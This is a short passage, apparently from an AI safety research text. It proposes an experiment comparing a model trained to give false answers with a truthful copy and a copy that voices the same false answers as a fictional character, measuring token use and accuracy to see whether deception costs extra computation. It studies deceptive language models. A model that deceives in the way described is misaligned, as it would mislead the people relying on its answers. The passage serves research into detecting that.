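In people, rehearsed lies seem to become easy, while lies about new questions stay slow. A trained model might likewise give familiar false answers without extra reasoning but need more for an unexpected follow-up question. The human experiments can suggest this hypothesis but are not evidence for it, because people learning to lie have to overcome a lifelong habit of giving the true answer, whereas developers can change a model's habits through training.

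To test the hypothesis, researchers could start with two copies of the same model. They would train one to give false answers to a set of questions in one context and true answers in another, so that it had to retain the true answers. They would train the other for just as long to always answer truthfully. At several points during training, they would count the tokens each copy used on the practised questions, on follow-up questions and on unrelated ones, and compare the copies' accuracy when they answered without written reasoning.

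A third copy would need to learn the same false answers, but as lines for a fictional character. If it used as many extra tokens as the deceptive copy, the extra processing would come from giving unusual answers, as it may have in the experiment by Morales and colleagues.

If the deceptive copy needed extra computation only on unfamiliar questions, the speed argument would be weak for training that mostly repeats familiar ones. Developers would have to keep asking new questions for efficiency to count against the deception.
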